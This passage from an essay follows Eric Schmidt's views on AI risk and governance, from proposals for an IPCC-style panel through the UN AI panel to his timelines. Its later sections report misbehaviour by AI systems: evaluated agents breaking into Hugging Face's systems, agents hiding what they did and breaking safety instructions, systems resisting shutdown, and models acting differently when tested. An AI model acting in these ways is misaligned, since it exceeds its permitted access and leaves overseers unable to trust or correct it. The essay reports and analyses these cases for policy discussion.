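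The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American think tank that generally opposes regulation, responded on the day in November when Schmidt repeated the idea at the Axios summit. In CEI's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, the economist James Broughel called an IPCC for AI a potential "historic mistake". Broughel argued that such bodies encourage groupthink and that the IPCC overstates bad news. Pouget and colleagues note the opposite accusation, that the IPCC makes overly optimistic predictions to reach political compromise. Both complaints are about pressure on scientists to agree, which a panel can reduce by publishing dissents.

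Broughel's colleague Jessica Melugin made a stronger argument in an opinion piece for Fox News. She thought Schmidt was naive about geopolitics because China and the EU were competing with American AI companies and would not judge them impartially. Schmidt could reply that shared facts are more necessary among rivals than among friends, as he had suggested in June when he wondered whether China had the same fears. But Melugin was right to expect that rivalry would hinder such an effort, as the UN found in 2026.

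All these critics suspected that the panel would lead to too much regulation. Schmidt's own record points to the opposite suspicion, that calling for study first was a respectable way to delay regulation. He had money at stake. In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, a written statement to a Senate forum apparently from November 2023, he listed makers of smaller AI models and said he was an investor in "many" such companies. Suleyman and Amodei were running AI companies when they signed the Carnegie summary. Schmidt's campaign to help America compete with China in technology had already drawn complaints about his influence. The Wire China reported that many people praised those efforts, while others thought he had too much sway.

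Schmidt disclosed his financial interest in AI to the senators, and that interest does not make his argument wrong. It is relevant to the panel's design, though, because a proposal that relies on voluntary disclosure, protects trade secrets and puts understanding before rules suits an investor in AI. The seven signatories asked for analysis free of "commercial bias" but did not say whether people with shares in AI companies could serve on the panel.

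### What governments built

The idea predated October 2023. France and Canada had pursued a similar plan in 2018, which became the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 28 countries and the EU. Pouget and colleagues say it was meant partly to build a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks. An article in the magazine Noema proposing a Global AI Observatory noted that people had been discussing an IPCC for AI for several years, and that such a body would have to work far faster than the IPCC.

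Two weeks after the op-ed, the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It commissioned a report there on the state of the science, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the report, and an interim version was ready for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. This was close to what Schmidt and Suleyman had asked for, but it is unclear whether the op-ed had any influence. Pouget and colleagues attribute the momentum behind it to the release of ChatGPT.

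The report dealt only with the risks of advanced, general-purpose AI. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record disagreements, but Bengio had full control of the text. Ireland's representative objected that its tone was "excessively negative". The report relied on published sources and could not take in secret or proprietary data, so it did not solve the disclosure problem. The full report followed in early 2025, and a second edition a year later. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises a session on a newly released edition, where one speaker wanted more attention to slower harms such as manipulation and anxiety about jobs.

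The UN took longer to set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel). The panel grew out of a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre. The General Assembly established it by consensus on 26 August 2025, as the UN records, and in February 2026 appointed 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026).

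The United States objected to the appointments. The Inquirer reported that its delegate said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," and added that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies. The panel has no authority over AI. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), allows it only to summarise existing research in reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Even so, the United States, which has many of the leading AI companies, distrusted the panel before it had published anything, which is the kind of rivalry Melugin had predicted.

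The negotiations had also reopened the question of whether governments should help guide the panel, which the op-ed passed over. Developing countries wanted governments to have this role and richer countries fiercely opposed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article by Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The richer countries largely won. Pouget and colleagues had advised against this outcome in 2024. They wanted the UN to run a slow, broad process with governments closely involved, and a separate group of scientists to report every year on advanced AI. They feared that a UN panel led by scientists alone might water down the material on risk and still fail to win governments' support.

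| | IPAIS (proposed) | Bletchley reports | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts from industry, universities, government and civil society worldwide | Bengio and a team of writers, with advisers from 30 countries, the EU and the UN | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Who appoints them | Left open | The British government set up the process | UN General Assembly |
| Scope | Capabilities, safety and security | Risks of advanced general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
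| Frequency | "Regularly" | Interim report in 2024, then about once a year | Once a year, plus briefs on single topics |
| Independence | No political appointees in charge; stable funding | Governments comment, but the chair controls the text | Meant to be free of influence from governments, companies and the UN |

The Bletchley reports are closest to IPAIS in scope, while the UN AI panel has the wide membership and permanence that IPAIS would have needed. The UN AI panel can also move fairly quickly. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began. In September it published a brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), about an incident from that summer.

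Its independence from industry is less secure. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Neither fact shows that anyone distorted a finding. But Schmidt and Suleyman had hoped that avoiding policy proposals would prevent questions about conflicts of interest, and it has not.

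### Understanding first, rules second

The main warning in July from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good rules but may miss the chance to use it if they wait until it is conclusive. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that science could not guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

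This is awkward for anyone who wants understanding to come before rules. Schmidt and Suleyman had a fair point that lawmakers who don't understand AI will regulate it badly, and others have since defended putting research first. *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024) argued that AI was still so young that regulation should give way to research. The IPAIS plan also would not have stopped governments from legislating while the panel worked. But the op-ed gave legislators who wanted to wait a good reason to do so, and Schmidt and Suleyman did not say in it how much understanding would be enough.

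Schmidt's warning about zero-day exploits shows how harmful waiting for proof can be. It was a forecast in May 2023, and clear evidence came only in April 2026, with Mythos Preview. A parliament that had waited for that evidence would have started drafting its law that spring, a few months before companies warned that time to prepare was running out.

The best defence of the op-ed is that the panel it proposed was meant to look ahead. A credible forecast in 2023 of what models could do by 2026 would have given lawmakers time to act. But they would have had to act on a disputed prediction, and critics such as Melugin already thought the IPCC's extreme scenarios misled policymakers.

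To get around this, Schmidt suggested in his Senate statement setting thresholds in advance, so that when a model gained a particular ability, people would "stop and consider" what to do. Lawmakers could then agree on a response before they knew when, or whether, they would need it. But someone would have to test the models and have the power to stop a company whose model reached a threshold. IPAIS would have had no such power, and in June Schmidt had thought that having government inspectors would be a big jump.

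## November 2023: the claim that guardrails are not enough

On 28 November 2023, almost six weeks after the Financial Times op-ed, Mike Allen of Axios interviewed Schmidt at the company's AI+ Summit in Washington. Axios (2023) summarized the interview in a few lines of its newsletter the next day, reporting Schmidt's view that the guardrails AI companies add to their products "aren't enough" to control capabilities that could endanger humanity within five to ten years. MeriTalk, a news site covering US government technology, published much longer quotations that considerably change the meaning of Axios's summary.

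### The guardrails he had in mind

Schmidt told Allen that the developers of all the big models had groups of people who "put constraints" on the models. His first example was a list of forbidden subjects: "thou shalt not talk about death, thou shalt not talk about killing". His second was Anthropic, which he said had hired people to design a constitution and trained its model with it. A constitution is a written set of principles, and during training the model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them, so that it learns a general standard as well as a list of banned topics.

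"The problem here is none of us believe that this is strong enough," Schmidt said. He seems to have used "us" to mean the technology people who, he said, had been meeting about the subject for a year. He named none of them and cited no test, so he was reporting insiders' opinions. Later in the interview he also said "it's not enough", but he was referring to everything companies and governments were doing together.

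MeriTalk does not quote Schmidt explaining why the guardrails were too weak, but his other remarks suggest an answer. A ban on topics controls what a chatbot talks about. It does much less to restrain a system that can run programs or send messages, because that system can do harm without discussing anything forbidden. A constitution should cover more, but a company can check that it has worked only by watching how the model behaves. In March, Schmidt had told Walter Isaacson about a model that learns to give the right answer when someone is checking. Neither guardrail is much use against a system that has its own goals and can hide them.

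### A different danger from May's

In London Schmidt had feared that evil people would get hold of a powerful model, but in Washington he treated that as the present and more manageable situation. He said that if an AI system does something bad today, "a human made it do it". Things would stop being fine "when the computers can begin to set their own objective function".

An objective function is the formula engineers choose to score how well a system is doing, and training adjusts the system to raise that score. For a program that plays Go, the formula might reward winning. Schmidt used the term loosely to mean a system's goals. He worried that a system able to choose its own goals might pursue something nobody had asked for. This was a concern about loss of control, whereas his May warning was about misuse.

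He asked Allen to imagine a supercomputer with guards around it that one day "discovers access to weapons". Nobody could be sure such a system would tell people the truth, so he thought it might be more important to build a truthful one before letting it near weapons. He called this "theoretical" but said a loss of human agency was possible and that many people thought it probable.

Schmidt had also wanted to keep AI away from weapons in 2018, but for a different reason. At the Munich Security Conference that February, he said he would not put AI "in charge of command and control" because it made too many errors (The Next Web's *Ex-Google CEO is relatively certain robots aren't going to kill us* (2018)). Engineers can find errors by testing and reduce them, but dishonesty is a harder problem because a dishonest system may pass the tests.

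### What the headlines got wrong

The Hill's *AI could endanger humanity in 5 years* (2023) turned the interview into a forecast of disaster and used only the low end of Schmidt's range. He had said five to ten years when Allen asked when computers would be able to set their own objectives, so he was estimating when a danger would begin. Axios had encouraged the mistake by applying that range to capabilities that "could endanger humanity".

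Both short reports also left out his reassurance. "We're going to be fine for some years," he said, because so many smart people, so much money and so much attention were going into the problem. He complained that people in the media who did not understand AI got "completely panicked, like we're going to build bombs and kill everybody". He expected trouble the following year mainly over copyright, misinformation and elections.

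The complaint is somewhat hypocritical, since in May he had defined his own concern as very many people "harmed or killed". He may only have meant, however, that companies were not building weapons on purpose. His reasons for calm are also weak. The smart people and the money were going into making AI more powerful as well as safer. And attention protects people only if they can see what a system is doing, which he doubted they could do with a system that might lie.

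### How far his dates had moved

Schmidt told Allen that the forecast for when AI would set its own objectives "had always been 20 years" but now looked like ten or less. Some people believed it would take two, three or four years, and he settled on "five to ten". At Munich in 2018, he had said he could "confidently predict" that "movie-inspired death scenarios" were one to two decades away.

He has since offered or repeated other dates. In July 2025 he thought it reasonable to predict "specialized AI savants in every field within five years" (Fortune, 2025). In a talk that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in March 2026, he described a "San Francisco consensus" that AI would soon improve itself and, within two to three years, reach superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any human's. In October 2026 he spoke to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. InternetUA's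 *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that interview, gives five to ten years for general AI and attributes the figure to experts.

| When he spoke | Event | Estimate | Years this gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | "Death scenarios" from films | One to two decades | 2028 to 2038 |
| May 2022 | AI chooses its own objectives | 20 years | 2042 |
| November 2023 | AI sets its own objectives | Five to ten years | 2028 to 2033 |
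| November 2023, other people's view | AI sets its own objectives | Two to four years | 2025 to 2027 |
| July 2025 | AI "savants" in every field | Within five years | By 2030 |
| March 2026, "San Francisco consensus" | Superintelligence | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |
| October 2026, attributed to experts | General AI | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |

Schmidt's estimates from May 2022 and November 2023 are the fairest to compare because both are for the same event. In those 18 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, he brought his estimated date forward by nine to 14 years.

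The 2023 estimate hardly looks like a change from the Munich remark, though, because the years 2028 to 2033 fall entirely inside the range he gave in 2018. The comparison is limited evidence, since he was using the 2018 figure to put the subject off ("let's worry about them in a while") and had said only a year earlier that general AI was decades away. Still, it suggests that his sense of urgency changed more between 2018 and 2023 than his dates did, since a danger ten years off had seemed to him a reason to wait, and by 2023 one five to ten years off seemed a reason to hurry.

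The later rows give dates for different events, so they can't show whether Schmidt has since become more or less alarmed. In them, he reports shorter forecasts than he was willing to make himself. In March 2026, he said of the prediction that human-like agents would arrive within a year or two, "We don't have the science for that yet."

### Eighteen years to a test ban

Schmidt explained the urgency by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he said, it took 18 years to get a treaty on test bans, and "We don't have that kind of time." The 18-year figure is correct. The United States dropped the bombs in August 1945 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain and the Soviet Union in August 1963. Eighteen years from the Axios interview would be 2041, well past the end of the range he gave.

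But the three powers negotiated for only the last five of those 18 years. They opened formal talks on a test ban in 1958 and signed in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Much of the delay came from a lack of will, so governments frightened enough by AI could presumably move faster. Their fear would have to come from a forecast, though, because AI has caused nothing comparable to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

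The treaty was also narrower than Schmidt's comparison suggests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, partly because the two superpowers could not agree on inspections. Other countries can detect the fallout from a test in the open air, but training an AI model happens inside a data centre and looks much like any other computing from the outside. In this respect it resembles an underground test, so a treaty on AI would probably need the inspectors Schmidt had hesitated over in June.

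Three years after the interview, OpenAI's leaders proposed something a little like a test ban for AI companies. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up. Companies would first have to agree on how to measure "smarter", a problem the negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban did not have, because whether a bomb has exploded is not a matter of degree.

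Schmidt told Allen that "the best path" was "some IPCC-like environment globally" that would give policymakers accurate information. He did not ask for a treaty in 2023, but MeriTalk reported that he also supported global regulation through bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He saw the declaration that governments had agreed at Bletchley Park that month as a "first taste of winning", and he praised President Biden's 30 October executive order on AI. He also said the engineers who led technology companies now wanted regulation, although in April he had preferred to let the industry sort itself out.

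A panel without powers is not enough to address the danger Schmidt had just described, and he partly conceded this: "We're not claiming this as the end solution, but it's the beginning."

### What 2026 showed about guardrails

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human help. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the breach the subject of its first brief, in September. It found that a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system.

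The panel's more immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were lagging, as it had warned in July. Better guardrails would address that problem. The panel's graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Safeguards designed today might then fail against agents that can understand and plan around them, and the panel said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling."

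Apart from the weapons, this is very close to the scenario Schmidt had sketched for Allen. Whether computers have begun to set their own objectives depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. On a strict reading they have not, because an agent that picks up an unintended goal during training or in the middle of a task has not deliberately chosen it. If such goals count, it happened less than three years after the interview, within the two to four years that Schmidt attributed to other people and earlier than his own estimate. On either reading, "a human made it do it" no longer explains everything that goes wrong.

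The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not take its uncertainty as a sign that people would keep control. It also did not give up on safeguards. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, argued that AI needs safeguards around the system as well as inside it, citing aviation and medicine, which rely on incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection.

A second piece of evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of the company's models causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section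 in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or to training in good behaviour, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

This supports Schmidt more directly than the Hugging Face breach does, since a single breach might be due to carelessness. If a model is safe mostly because it is not yet capable enough to do great harm, it will become less safe as it improves. Anthropic's own wording also supports this. It considered its models "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, but thought its protections only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had a severe, unnoticed flaw running through all its behaviour. It also acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

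Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

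Guardrails against ordinary misuse have also failed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous material. The gap made the company's earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons look too favourable. Such failures don't make guardrails useless, and Schmidt never said they were.

### Who would pull the plug

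In Stockholm in 2016, Schmidt had offered the off switch as a reason not to worry, but by December 2024 he was describing it as something people had to prepare. "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it," he told ABC News (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). He wanted somebody to have a "hand on the plug, metaphorically", and said people would have to make sure the AI could not block them. He also said government had a role, citing Kissinger's view that technologists should not make these decisions alone.

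He did not say who would decide that a system had begun to improve itself, or what would happen if one company unplugged its system and its rivals kept theirs running. In his March 2026 talk he said AI progress was "not stoppable or controllable by any government or any single individual corporation", which makes the second question harder. A company could still follow his advice and unplug its own system, but that would achieve little if rivals were close behind. Shutting a system down may not work reliably either. According to Rudaw's report on the UN panel's July assessment, the experts found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down.

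In the same talk, Schmidt said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, was "not happening yet". In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic took the same view of its own work, but reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. It warned that full self-improvement might make humans more likely to lose control.

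In September 2026, Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026) repeated, by way of the Times of India, Schmidt's advice to unplug AI agents once they develop a language people can't understand. The article gives no date or occasion for the remark, which may be a couple of years old, so it is poor evidence of what he thought that month. The October interview with Tangen certainly took place, but the published accounts concentrate on business, jobs and competition with China. *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026) adds that Schmidt owns roughly 1% of Anthropic, whose guardrails he had called too weak. His stake could be worth $20 billion if the company goes public at the valuation it wants.

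In November Schmidt, who had himself warned about AI's dangers, complained to Axios that the AI industry did "a terrible job of marketing our benefits" and talked only about the negatives (TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*). On 29 November, a social media post quoted him as saying that self-improvement was "occurring now, this month" and that its pace was so shocking he could not keep up. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026) reproduced the post without naming the interview, so the quotation is less well sourced than the others. If it is accurate, Schmidt believed by then that AI had met the condition he set in December 2024 for seriously considering unplugging it.
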